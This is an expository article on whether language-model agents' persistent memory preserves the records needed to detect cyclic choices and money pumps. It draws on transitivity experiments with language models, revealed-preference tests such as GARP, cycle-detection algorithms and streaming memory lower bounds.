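# Whether Persistent Memory in Language-Model Agents Preserves the Evidence of Cyclic Choices

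## Cyclic choices, and why an agent needs memory to see its own

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Companies and individuals give these agents work that runs for weeks and sometimes involves spending money. The model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so an agent can learn about its past choices only from text that software has saved. This matters especially when the choices form a cycle, because no single choice in a cycle looks wrong.

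Take an agent that manages the website of a small firm and may move it between three hosting plans, Alder, Birch and Cedar. The site starts on Alder. In three separate sessions, a week apart, the agent makes these swaps:

| Date | Given up | Received | Fee | Holding afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Alder | Birch | $5 | Birch | $5 |
| 9 March | Birch | Cedar | $5 | Cedar | $10 |
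| 16 March | Cedar | Alder | $5 | Alder | $15 |

Each row makes sense by itself. Birch may have more storage than Alder, Cedar may have quicker support than Birch, and Alder may have fewer outages than Cedar; $5 is little to pay for any of these. After the third row, however, the firm has the plan it began with and $15 less. (This assumes that neither the plans nor the firm's needs changed in those two weeks. If Alder had improved on 12 March, going back might well have been worth the fee.)

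A link is one relation of the form "x chosen over y". The table contains three links: Birch over Alder, Cedar over Birch, and Alder over Cedar. A set of choices is cyclic when its links form a closed loop, as these do. Economists also call such choices intransitive, since transitivity requires that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting point with less money because it paid fees along the way. Cyclic choices can also occur without fees, e.g. when a model's answers to three hypothetical questions form a loop.

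Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a version set in a university in 1955. A dean offers a full professorship at $5,000, then for a $20 bribe an assistant professorship at $6,000, then for another $20 an associate professorship at $5,500, and for a last $20 the full professorship again. The victim has a reason for each trade, since the assistant post pays much more than the full one and each step back up gives more prestige for only slightly less money. The victim chooses by prestige when the pay gap is small and by pay when it is large, and this ordinary way of comparing jobs is enough to produce a cycle.

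### Why the loop is invisible from inside one session

Unlike the professor, the agent does not sit through all three trades in one meeting. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) explains that a model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes the scores for each next token from the text that precedes it. An answer therefore depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and on the text in front of it. Instructions in that text have an effect only while they remain there. A lasting change requires further training, which ordinary use does not involve.

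The context window is the limited text a model can read at once. On 16 March it holds the day's request, standing instructions, and whatever else the surrounding software puts there. The weights are the same as on 2 March, so unless the software supplies a record of the earlier trades, the agent compares Cedar with Alder as if for the first time.

Persistent memory is any store outside the context window that carries information from one session to the next. Evidence of a loop can disappear when this memory is written, stored or read. In writing, the system turns a session into an entry, which for 2 March may say "site now on Birch" and omit Alder and the fee. In storage, a later process may merge or overwrite entries, replacing the line about Birch with "site now on Cedar". In reading, the software selects entries for the new session, and a search for "Cedar" may return the trade of 9 March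 but not the one of 2 March. Even if the disk holds a complete transcript, the agent can't use it unless the software loads it into the context window.

An assistant may also record a user's choices, for example when someone mentions in three separate chats that they have changed hosting plans. These records can reveal a loop in the same way as records of the agent's own choices, but the user may have had reasons that never came up in conversation. An agent can stop trading when it finds a loop in its own choices, but an assistant can at most point out a user's loop.

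Mixing the user's choices with the agent's can produce a cycle that neither of them made alone. Suppose the user picks Birch over Alder, the agent on its own authority picks Cedar over Birch, and the user later picks Alder over Cedar. The user's choices fit the ranking Birch, Alder, Cedar, and the agent made only one choice, so neither was inconsistent. But a memory that omits who made each choice will show a cycle. The MIT economist Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that a consistency check on a model likewise applies to choices attributed to one decision-maker, so the tester should fix a role and compare answers within it.

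### Do language models choose in loops?

Language models do make cyclic choices, at rates that depend heavily on the questions and how they are asked. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) had ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models choose between pairs of gambles. A typical pair offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00 or an 8/24 chance of $4.75. They collected 60,000 choices, using five sets of gambles, six ways of writing the numbers and ten random seeds. They then ran 600 comparisons, testing two statistical definitions of transitive choice against an unrestricted alternative, and found substantial evidence against transitivity in 11. All 11 came from versions tuned for chat or for following instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They ran each trial separately, in what they call a "memory-less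 environment", so that no choice could influence another.

Those models are several generations old. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, reported that the probability of a loop among three randomly drawn options fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% for the largest models tested.

In September 2026, Chawla, Thompson and Young tested whether loops like these are accidents that occur when a model has one ranking but randomness in how it produces answers occasionally flips a pair. They rejected this explanation in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and in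 both orders.

If a model had a single score for every item and merely added independent noise to it, its choice frequencies would obey a condition known as strong stochastic transitivity. Whenever the model picks i over j and j over k at least half the time, it must pick i over k at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices:

p(i over k) ≥ max[p(i over j), p(j over k)]

For nearly every model and task, the real frequencies broke the condition by more than simulated data from one noisy ranking did. The excess remained when the team looked at one wording and one order at a time. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. But the condition rules out more than loops. A model that picks i over j 90% of the time,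 j over k 90% of the time, and i over k only 60% of the time breaks it without a loop. The test is therefore evidence against the accident theory, but it doesn't measure how often choices are cyclic.

What Chawla and colleagues propose instead is that a model holds several consistent rankings and that each answer draws on one of them. Consistent rankings can add up to a loop, as Condorcet showed for voters in the eighteenth century. The hosting plans can illustrate it. Suppose a model holds these three rankings with equal weight:

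- Alder, Cedar, Birch
- Cedar, Birch, Alder
- Birch, Alder, Cedar

Two of the three rankings put Birch above Alder, two put Cedar above Birch, and two put Alder above Cedar. If each session independently draws one of the three at random, and the fee never deters the agent, the chance of all three swaps in the table is (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%. No single ranking contains a loop, so the agent could detect the problem only by comparing sessions, however carefully it examined its preferences within one.

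In most cases the mixture predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did. But the results that Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) published in November, in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, fit the mixture badly. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two moral violations was worse, and read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output. Seven moral principles give a set of 21 pairs. Each model faced 12 such sets, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders, or 60 sets in total across the models. A single ranking fitted 36 of them when the test was whether the model gave the higher-ranked violation a probability of at least 50% in every pair. Only 8 passed when the threshold rose to 90%. The 24 sets that failed even the 50% test each contained at least one loop, though each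 set has 35 possible triples and a loop in any one of them was enough to fail it.

A mixture of rankings can produce only certain frequencies. Around a loop of three options, the probabilities of the three links can add up to at most 2, so the two-thirds in the hosting illustration is as strong as such a loop can get when all its links are equal. Only 13 of the 60 sets met the conditions for a mixture. This counts against the proposal as a general account, but Chawla and colleagues tested which model predicts better, while Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture could produce the observed probabilities, using different language models with reasoning switched off. The cause of the loops remains open. Another result bears directly on memory. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, the averages hid the loops, and four of the five models fitted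 a single ranking.

Cycles are rarer when the options come with plain numbers. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between portfolios with a stated expected return and risk, and the choices seldom formed cycles. The models did react to things that should not matter, such as an option's position in the menu or the presence of a plainly worse third option. By contrast, *Back to Blackwell* (2026) treats cyclic rankings as a common problem when language models judge other models' answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such tests as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the domain, which seems a fair summary of the disagreement.

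Models appear to choose more consistently when they reason before answering. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared models that write out a train of thought first with models that answer at once. It tested transitivity by asking about all three pairs in a triple and measuring the share of triples without a contradiction. One triple consisted of a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death, and a silence that leads to a death. The reasoning models complied more closely with the axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. In February 2026 Andrews summarised this work as finding widespread violations, with substantially better compliance among models that use additional reasoning tokens, and kept that summary in the August revision. Better reasoning does not replace memory, because without memory a model that thinks at length about Cedar and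 Alder on 16 March still has no access to the trade of 2 March.

None of these experiments had an agent pay for swaps in separate sessions, and none tested the strongest models of late 2026 with reasoning switched on. It is therefore unknown how often a current agent would make the three swaps in the table.

### The objection that only a forgetful agent can be pumped

Andrews also cites Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), who observed that intransitive preferences leave a language model directly open to money pumps. A natural objection is that the pump works only on an agent without memory. An agent that remembers 2 March may still prefer Alder to Cedar but decline to pay to go back to Alder.

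Memory could save the agent money. Suppose its rule is never to pay to return to a plan it has left, unless something has changed. It then refuses the third swap and stays on Cedar, having lost $10. A stricter rule forbids it to take any option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, it refuses the swap to Cedar on 9 March, because it gave up Alder a week earlier and likes Alder better. It stays on Birch, having lost $5.

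Those who object usually have in mind what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the assumption that whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what can still be reached from there. On this assumption, the history of the trades is irrelevant to whether the next choice is rational, but the agent may still remember it. An agent might recall every trade perfectly and still hold that money already spent is no reason for or against the next choice, which is the common advice about sunk costs.

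Some pumps also don't depend on the agent's past. Gustafsson grants that the standard version fails against an agent that knows of all three offers in advance. Such an agent works backwards from the last offer, accepts the first swap and refuses the second. But a different arrangement does work against it. The agent holds Alder and knows the following terms. It can pay $5 now to keep Alder for good. If it declines, it can move to Cedar for good. If it declines that too, it can choose between Birch and Alder, free of charge.

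At the last step, the agent would take Birch, which it prefers to Alder. The middle step is therefore a choice between Cedar and Birch, and it would take Cedar. The first step is then a choice between Alder less $5 and Cedar, so it pays the $5. It could have kept Alder without paying by declining every offer. It loses the full $5 at the first decision, when it has no earlier trade to remember.

So remembering trades does not settle whether an agent's preferences are sound. The agent that refuses on 16 March still has cyclic preferences, and it now keeps a plan that it likes less than the one on offer. Losing money does not settle the question either. Gustafsson requires that the victim of a pump know the whole set-up beforehand, because losing money to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. If an agent remembers nothing between sessions and only the hosting company keeps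 the invoices, the company knows more, and the agent's $15 loss may be due more to its lack of memory than to its preferences.

The objection helps the agent only if its memory holds the right information. On 16 March, a store that reads "site on Cedar since 9 March, $5 paid" is a memory in the ordinary sense, but it gives the agent no reason to refuse.

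## What a record must hold before a cycle can be found in it

A choice record is a stored entry for one choice: what the agent took, what it gave up or refused, the prices, the date and who chose. A full record of the swap on 9 March might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Taken | Cedar |
| Given up | Birch |
| Other offers refused | none |
| Fee | $5, paid by the firm |
| Date | 9 March |
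| Circumstances | Birch's support took two days to answer a request |
| Chosen by | the agent, without consulting the user |

A program can find a loop from the options alone, but it needs the remaining fields to work out what the agent lost through the loop and whether the loop was a mistake.

### Following the arrows

Picture each option as a point and each choice as an arrow from the option taken to the option given up. When a new choice "x over y" arrives, the program starts at y and follows the arrows it has already drawn. If it reaches x, then earlier choices had already placed y above x, directly or by way of other options, and the new arrow closes a loop. If it runs out of arrows first, there is no new loop. In either case it then adds the arrow from x to y. The three-swap example runs as follows:

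1. On 2 March the agent takes Birch over Alder. The program starts at Alder, which has no outgoing arrows, and draws Birch → Alder.
2. On 9 March the agent takes Cedar over Birch. The program starts at Birch, follows the arrow to Alder and can go no further. It draws Cedar → Birch.
3. On 16 March the agent takes Alder over Cedar. The program starts at Cedar and follows the arrows to Birch and then to Alder, the option just taken. The three choices form a loop, and their fees add up to $15.

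The order of the records makes no difference to the result, since whichever of the three arrows comes last will close the loop.

*Incremental Cycle Detection, Topological Ordering, and Strong Component Maintenance* (Haeupler, Kavitha and colleagues, 2011) analyses this search. At worst, the search follows every stored link each time a new one arrives, so the total work for m links grows with m². The program can avoid much of this work by keeping the options in an ordered list. A set of links is free of loops exactly when the options can be listed so that every link points down the list. After 9 March the list is Cedar, Birch, Alder. A new link from x to y needs no search if x is already above y. If y is above x, the program searches from y but can ignore everything below x. If it finds no loop, it moves the options it visited to just below x.

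With n options and m links, the program follows arrows at most nm + m times in total. For 100 options and 1,000 links, that is 101,000 steps, compared with about 500,000 for the plain search. Once a loop exists, no such list is possible, and the program must track groups of options that loops connect. Haeupler and colleagues also give a method for this. *Almost-Linear Time Algorithms for Incremental Graphs* (Chen, 2023) presents the first method whose total time is almost proportional to the number of links. An agent that makes a few trades a day does not need this method, because a computer follows a thousand arrows in a small fraction of a second.

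### Taking away one field at a time

Suppose the memory omits the option given up, so that its entries read "took Birch, $5", "took Cedar, $5" and "took Alder, $5". Each entry then supplies only one of the two options needed to draw an arrow. If the program is given Alder as the site's starting option, it can fill the gap by assuming that each swap gave up the option named in the previous entry. This works only while the series is complete. If the 9 March entry for Cedar is missing, the program will wrongly infer that the agent left Birch for Alder on 16 March. It will then report a loop of two swaps costing $10, when the actual loop had three swaps and cost $15.

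A record must also give each option its own name and use it every time. Suppose Birch is the plan with 50 GB of storage and the entry for 9 March reads "Cedar over the 50 GB plan". On 16 March the program goes from Cedar to "the 50 GB plan" and stops, because the arrow to Alder starts at a point named Birch. Giving two options the same name can create loops that never existed. Suppose the host sells Alder Basic and Alder Pro, and the memory calls both Alder. An agent that moves from Alder Basic to Birch, then to Cedar and then to Alder Pro may be moving up a consistent ranking, yet its record contains a loop. Dean and Martin (2011) warn in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* that grouping goods into categories can introduce inconsistencies of this kind into data on household purchases.

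If the record omits the fee, the program still finds the loop but can't calculate what it cost the agent. The fee is also evidence that the agent preferred each plan to the one it left. An agent that considers all three plans equally good could swap among them for free all year without contradicting itself, but if it values money, it would not pay $5 to move from one to another. The record must also show who paid whom, because hosting companies sometimes offer a credit to customers who switch. An agent that collected $5 on each of the three swaps would have gained $15 from the loop.

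The date and circumstances of a choice show whether a return to an earlier option had a reason. If Alder fixed its outages on 12 March, then Alder before that day and Alder after it are two options. A program given this information can draw them as two points, which removes the loop. But this method is easy to abuse, because if every new session counted as a new circumstance, each plan would become a different option each week, and no series of choices could form a loop. The entry should therefore state what changed, e.g. "outages fixed on 12 March", so that someone can check whether the change was real and whether it mattered to the choice.

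If the record doesn't identify the chooser, the program joins the choices of different people or systems, as when the user and the agent each contribute part of a loop. Dean and Martin measured the effect of such mixing using two years of packaged food and drink purchases by 977 households in the Denver area. They calculated the cheapest set of links to delete so that no loop remained, where the cost of a link was how much more the household paid than it would have for the alternative. For a single household, the deleted links came to 0.16% of total spending on average. When they pooled the choices of 30 households, the figure rose to about 12%, higher than the 8.12% for pools of simulated households that bought at random. For an agent, the chooser field should also include the model's version. A provider may replace the model between 2 and 16 March, and two models that are each consistent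 can form a loop together, just as two households can.

### Statements of preference and refused offers

"Took Cedar, gave up Birch, paid $5" describes an event and supports one arrow with a price attached. "The user prefers Cedar" is a conclusion that a person or program drew from some event, and it omits what Cedar was preferred to. A program that reads it cautiously can't draw any arrow, while one that reads it as "Cedar over everything" draws too many. The second program will treat the swap of 16 March as reversing an earlier choice of Cedar over Alder, although the agent had never chosen between those two before. The sentence may also present the agent's choice as the user's preference. Three such sentences in a row, with Birch, Cedar and Alder as the favorite in turn, look like one preference that changed twice, so a program that keeps preferences up to date would have good reason to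 delete the older two.

It is also doubtful whether a model has a preference that such a sentence could report. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* accepts tests of choice consistency as diagnostics of a trained system, but not as evidence that a language model has a stable utility function in the welfare-economics sense. A record of the event is useful whether or not the model has such a preference.

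Refused offers are evidence too. Suppose that in February, while the site was on Alder, the host offered a free move to Cedar and the agent declined. The refusal ranks Alder at least as high as Cedar, which adds the arrow Alder → Cedar. The agent takes Birch over Alder on 2 March, as before. When it takes Cedar over Birch on 9 March, the program follows the arrows from Birch to Alder to Cedar and finds a loop a week before the third swap.

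The price of a refused offer matters as much as the price of an accepted one. If the February offer had cost $5, refusing it would show only that the agent did not consider Cedar worth $5 more than Alder. The agent might still have liked Cedar slightly better. A refusal is also easy to lose because the site stays where it was and the host sends no invoice, so a memory built from receipts or from the current state of the account will contain no sign of it.

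When an agent chooses from more than two options, the log needs to include the full menu. PrefGraph, a software package for checking choices, uses the menu to draw an arrow from the chosen option to each of the others, so one choice among five options yields four arrows. The menu also matters because an added option can reverse the choice between two others. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* describes a case in which GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, screened a job applicant. The model chose a phone interview over a hold on the application, but chose the hold when the menu also included outright rejection. These two choices form a loop of two arrows. Without a record of the menus, a reader could not see that the third option may have caused the loop.

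### Purchases of quantities at changing prices

An agent that buys storage and network traffic every month doesn't swap one named plan for another. It chooses quantities, and prices change between purchases. Economists have a test for this situation, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) survey in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. A bundle is the list of quantities in one purchase. Bundle s is revealed preferred to bundle t if the buyer could have afforded t when it bought s, that is, if t cost no more than s at the prices of that day:

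pₛ·xₛ ≥ pₛ·xₜ

Here x stands for the quantities, p for the prices, and p·x for the total cost. If t cost less than s, s is strictly revealed preferred to t. If t cost more than s, buying s reveals no preference between them, since the buyer may have wanted t but lacked the money.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids any loop in which bundle 1 is revealed preferred to bundle 2, bundle 2 to bundle 3, and so on up to bundle K, and bundle K is strictly revealed preferred to bundle 1. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous and strictly increasing utility function explains all of them. So if the purchases satisfy GARP, no other test of them could show that the buyer failed to maximise such a function.

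The table restates a two-purchase violation from Dean and Martin, using storage and traffic as the goods. The buyer has $10 for each purchase.

| Purchase | Price of storage | Price of traffic | Units bought (storage, traffic) | Cost | Cost of the other bundle that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $2 | 1, 4 | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $3 | $1 | 3, 1 | $10 | $7 |

On the first occasion, the buyer could have bought the second bundle and had $2 left. On the second, it could have bought the first bundle and had $3 left. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP.

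Echenique, Lee and Shum turned such violations into a sum of money in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011). They imagine a trader who knows the buyer's habits and purchases each bundle on the day when it is cheap. The trader gets the first bundle for $7 at the second day's prices and sells it to the buyer for $10 at the first day's prices, then gets the second bundle for $8 and sells it for $10. The profit is $5. The money pump index of a loop is this profit divided by what the buyer spent on the purchases in the loop:

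index = [ (10 − 8) + (10 − 7) ] / (10 + 10) = 25%

In Dean and Martin's other example, a buyer takes two units of storage and three of traffic on the first occasion, then makes the same second purchase as in the first example. This buyer also violates GARP, but the cross-costs are $8 and $9, so the index is only 15%. The trader is fictional in both examples, and the index measures what someone could have extracted, whereas the firm in the three-swap example really paid $15.

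In two years of supermarket data, Echenique and colleagues found that 396 of 494 households violated GARP. The average money pump index was about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 in a typical month. Of the 396 households, 395 could be identified by searching for loops of two purchases, and extending the search to loops of three and four added one more.

Checking whether any violation exists is easy. *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, by Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, describes a test whose running time grows with the square of the number of purchases, whereas the usual method's grew with the cube. The test sorts the purchases into groups whose members can all reach one another along the arrows, then looks for a strict link inside a group.

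Averaging the index over every loop is much harder. The 26 four-week periods in the supermarket data allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible loops, and Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues proved, in a comment with the same title as the original paper, that computing the exact mean or median is computationally hard. In *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, Kader (2026) estimates both by sampling. The method shuffles the purchases into a random order, then checks every pair and every unbroken stretch of three or more, joining the end of each stretch to its start to form a loop. For 26 purchases, that makes 625 loops per shuffle. Each pair appears in every shuffle, but any given longer loop appears in only some, so Kader weights each loop in inverse proportion to how often it appears. The weighted average approaches the true mean as the number of shuffles grows.

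For the same 396 households, Kader's estimate averaged 6.07% of spending. The older shortcut of counting only loops of up to four purchases gave 6.10%, so it loses almost no accuracy on data like these. For 75 of the households, all loops have the same index, so the exact mean is known, and the estimate matched it. Kader notes that random shuffles would rarely find a loop if a set of purchases contained only very long ones.

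*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) proposes a different measure, the total amount that a trader could extract from the buyer's whole set of purchases. Its standard for the buyer is stricter than GARP.

All of these calculations require the cost of a bundle on a day when the buyer bought something else. Receipts may not contain it, since a receipt lists no price for a good the buyer did not buy. Echenique and colleagues had to drop 12.5% of the purchases because they lacked a price for some brands in every period. They also saw a coupon only when a household used it. An agent that saves its invoices but not the price lists it consulted would leave the same gaps.

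Finding no cycle in a record is weak evidence that the choices were consistent. Dean and Martin point out that any pattern of purchases satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if the buyer's budgets never overlap. Echenique and colleagues simulated households that spent their budgets at random and found that only three or four in 494 violated GARP, far fewer than among the real households.

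### What a loop does not prove

A loop can come from chance. Suppose an agent has one steady ranking of the three plans but picks the wrong plan from a pair one time in ten. Its choices from the three pairs will form a loop with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. For an agent that flips a coin each time, the probability is 25%. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) treats loops as a minor problem for economic theory if they come from such noise, and describes telling them apart from truly cyclic preferences as a problem that was apparently unsolved before that paper.

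In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) object that Kalenscher and colleagues' brain study, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, classified people as intransitive using a numerical index that was not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the participants with two models that allow a person's choices to vary, one of which treats each answer as a draw from a mixture of consistent rankings. Such methods need many choices from the same pair, and an agent at work may face each pair only once. A single loop in its records therefore can't show whether the agent has cyclic preferences or went round by accident, though it does show that the agent lost $15.

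Tastes can change between choices, and so can instructions. If the firm asked for more storage in the first week, quicker support in the second and fewer outages in the third, each swap carried out the request in force at the time. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* gives a similar explanation for some loops in animal experiments, where a single test may mix different motivations. Echenique and colleagues looked for changing tastes in purchases of ice cream, which people buy most in summer. Seasonal tastes do not seem to explain the loops in that data. If they did, comparisons between summer and winter should have produced the worst violations, but the index averaged 1.52% for those and 2.16% for comparisons between winter and spring, both seasons of low demand. However, a business may change its instructions to an agent far more abruptly than a household changes its diet.

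The options or the buyer's need for them may also change. An agent that bought a year's storage in one session has a good reason to buy none in the next. Echenique and colleagues grouped purchases into four-week periods partly to reduce the effect of stockpiling.

Even when nothing changed, the recorded prices may be wrong. The supermarket data gave shelf prices, but some households paid less because they had coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors about as large as the usual variation in coupon discounts could account for the loops, and found that they could account for every one. The test is lenient by design, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, only about 5% of the loops were too costly to explain this way. A memory of hosting fees could contain the same mistake. If the host waived the charge each time and the agent recorded the list price, its records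 would show a $15 loss for three free moves.

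## How much a memory can discard and still reveal a cycle

The search for a loop relies on a stored record of every link. An agent's notes could be much shorter if software could drop most links and keep a digest that still showed when a new choice closed a loop. Computer scientists call this a streaming problem. A program reads a series of items once, in order, takes limited notes, and cannot go back to anything it did not write down. Software that updates an agent's memory after each session and then deletes the transcript has the same restriction.

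### Why any link may turn out to matter

Suppose the agent chooses between two plans each time the firm opens a new site. So far, every offer has paired one of Alder, Birch and Cedar with one of Dogwood, Elm and Fir, which makes nine possible pairs. Whenever a pair came up, the agent chose the plan from the first group. Each pair either came up or didn't, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible records. None of them contains a cycle, because the agent never chose a plan from the second group over one from the first.

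Now the host offers Birch and Fir, and the agent takes Fir. This choice completes a cycle if and only if the record contains Birch over Fir.

If the memory has fewer than 512 possible contents, two different records must produce the same contents. Those records differ in at least one pair. Suppose one contains Birch over Fir and the other does not. If the agent then takes Fir over Birch, the program receives the same memory and the same new choice in both cases, so it gives the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them. To catch every loop without false alarms, the program therefore needs a memory with at least 512 possible contents, or nine bits, one for each pair.

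Detecting a loop of three links takes no less memory than detecting a reversal, which is a loop of two. Suppose the agent chooses Fir over a new plan, Ginkgo, and then Ginkgo over Birch. These two choices close a loop under exactly the same condition as before, so the memory still needs nine bits. With n options in two equal groups, there are n²/4 pairs that take one option from each group, and the memory needs one bit for each pair. For 1,000 options, that is 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes.

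This argument is an instance of the INDEX problem from communication theory. Alice holds a string of m bits and Bob holds a position in the string. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing his position, and Bob must name the bit at that position. Here the past record is Alice's string, the memory is her message, and the new choice is Bob's position. Borradaile, Mathieu and Migler (2018) used this reduction in *Lower bounds for testing digraph connectivity with one-pass streaming algorithms* to show that tolerating errors saves little memory. A program that detects loops with probability better than (1 + ε)/2 needs memory proportional to εm, where m is the number of links, even if it uses random numbers. Flipping a coin corresponds to ε = 0, while a program that is right three times in four (ε = ½) still needs memory proportional to the number of links.

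When the agent has compared only a few of the possible pairs, the memory needs more than one bit per link because it must also record which options each link joins. Baweja, Jia and Woodruff (2021), in *An Efficient Semi-Streaming PTAS for Tournament Feedback Arc Set with Few Passes*, raised the bound to the order of m log(n²/m) bits for n options and m links. To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose the agent once chose Birch over exactly one of eight plans, numbered 0 to 7. If it later chooses plans 4, 5, 6 and 7 over Birch, a loop appears only if the plan it once rejected is among those four. Other sets of four test the other binary digits of the rejected plan's number, so the memory must hold all three digits. For 1,000 options and 10,000 links, the bound is about 66,000 bits, up to a constant factor. Baweja and colleagues point out that a complete list of the links fits into the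 same order of space, so in the worst case no digest is much smaller than the full record.

### Reading the record a second time

If the transcripts are still on disk, a program with small notes can read them more than once. One reading requires memory of order n², where n is the number of options. *Vertex Ordering Problems in Directed Graph Streams* (Chakrabarti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) shows that p readings require at least about n^(1+c/p) for some constant c, so it remained possible that a second reading would greatly reduce the memory needed. For the closely related problem of whether one option can reach another along the arrows, the best earlier result for two readings ruled out only memories smaller than about n^(7/6). With 1,000 options and constants ignored, n^(7/6) is about 3,200, while n² is a million.

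Assadi and Raz (2020) closed most of this gap in *Near-Quadratic Lower Bounds for Two-Pass Graph Streaming Algorithms*. They proved that two readings still require n^(2−o(1)) bits, where the exponent approaches 2 as n grows. Their theorem is about reachability, which a program must determine to know whether a new choice closes a loop. Ghosh and Kuchlous (2024), in *New Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Streaming Tournaments*, note that the bound also applies to detecting loops. The proof uses records in which the answer depends on a single link between two large sets of options, and links elsewhere in the record determine which one. A program with small notes can't identify that link on the first reading, so on the second it must keep nearly every link between the two sets.

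Estimating the degree of inconsistency instead of asking only whether a loop exists does not reduce the memory needed either. Dean and Martin measured inconsistency by the lowest total weight of links that must be deleted to remove every loop. Chakrabarti and colleagues show that estimating even the smallest number of such links to within a constant factor takes memory of order n² when the record is read only once. The estimate must be zero exactly when the record has no loop, so it can also be used to detect loops.

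### When a count for each option is enough

If the agent compares every pair of options exactly once, a program needs only to count how many times each option won to detect a cycle.

If the choices contain no loop, they form a full ranking. The top option beats all n − 1 others, the next beats n − 2, and so on down to the last, which beats none. Conversely, if the win counts are n − 1, n − 2, ..., 0, the option with n − 1 wins never lost, so it can't be part of a loop. Once it is removed, the same reasoning applies to the next option, and so on until none are left. The record is therefore free of loops exactly when all the win counts differ. For example, Alder, Birch and Cedar win 2, 1 and 0 comparisons if the agent consistently ranks them in that order, but one each if its choices form a loop.

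With 1,000 options there are 499,500 pairs, so storing one bit per pair takes 499,500 bits. A counter that runs from 0 to 999 takes 10 bits, so 1,000 counters take 10,000 bits, about a fiftieth as many. In general, n counters need about n log n bits. The INDEX argument doesn't apply here because it relies on a later choice that tests an earlier pair, and no pair comes up twice.

Ghosh and Kuchlous show that the counts also reveal which options the loops connect. The program lists the options from fewest losses to most, then tests the first option, the first two, and so on. For each group, it adds up wins minus losses and compares the total with the number of options inside the group times the number outside. If the two numbers are equal, every option in the group beat every option outside it, so no loop crosses the boundary. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar form a loop and all three beat Dogwood.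 Each of the three has two wins and one loss, so their total is 3, which equals 3 × 1. The first one or two options fail the test, so a loop must connect all three. The counts do not show what the agent paid or the loop's direction, since both directions give the same counts.

They can also mislead if some pairs are missing. The two records below cover the same five plans.

| Record with a loop | Record without a loop |
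|---|---|
| Birch over Alder | Birch over Elm |
| Cedar over Birch | Cedar over Birch |
| Alder over Cedar | Alder over Cedar |
| Dogwood over Elm | Dogwood over Alder |

In both records, Alder, Birch and Cedar have one win and one loss each, Dogwood has one win, and Elm has one loss. The record on the right is a chain from Dogwood down to Elm. No program given only these counts can distinguish the two records.

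The memory required grows as the comparisons become less complete. Ghosh and Kuchlous prove that when k pairs are missing or have choices in both directions, n + k units of memory are necessary and sufficient, ignoring logarithmic factors. This approach suits a laboratory test such as that of Chawla and colleagues, who had models compare every pair among 50 items. They could keep a separate set of counters for each wording and order. The approach is little help to a working agent that has compared only 40 of the 4,950 pairs among 100 plans. In that case k = 4,910, and the agent's software would do better to store the 40 choices.

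The three-swap example allows a different shortcut. In a plain series of swaps, each link runs from the new plan to the one the agent just left, so a loop closes exactly when the agent returns to a plan it has held before. The software needs only a list of those plans, with the total fees the firm had paid when the agent left each one: Alder $0, Birch $5, Cedar $10. When the agent pays another $5 to return to Alder, the total reaches $15, and subtracting the $0 recorded for Alder gives the cost of the loop. This works only for a single unbroken series. A refused offer, like the free move to Cedar in the earlier example, breaks the series and can close a loop before the agent returns to any plan. Choices made for several sites also break the series.

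### Why a ranking cannot replace an incomplete record

A ranking stores past choices compactly, using about 8,500 bits for 1,000 options, but it can lead to false reports of cycles. Suppose the agent has chosen Alder over Birch and Alder over Cedar, and the software stores the ranking Alder, Birch, Cedar. This ranking fits both choices, but it also places Birch above Cedar, which the agent has never compared. If the agent later chooses Cedar over Birch, a program that checks the choice against the ranking will report a cycle that doesn't exist.

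A more lenient program that treated the ranking as provisional and swapped Birch and Cedar would miss some real reversals. An agent that had actually chosen Birch over Cedar would leave the same ranking in memory, so the program would not detect the reversal when that agent later chose Cedar over Birch.

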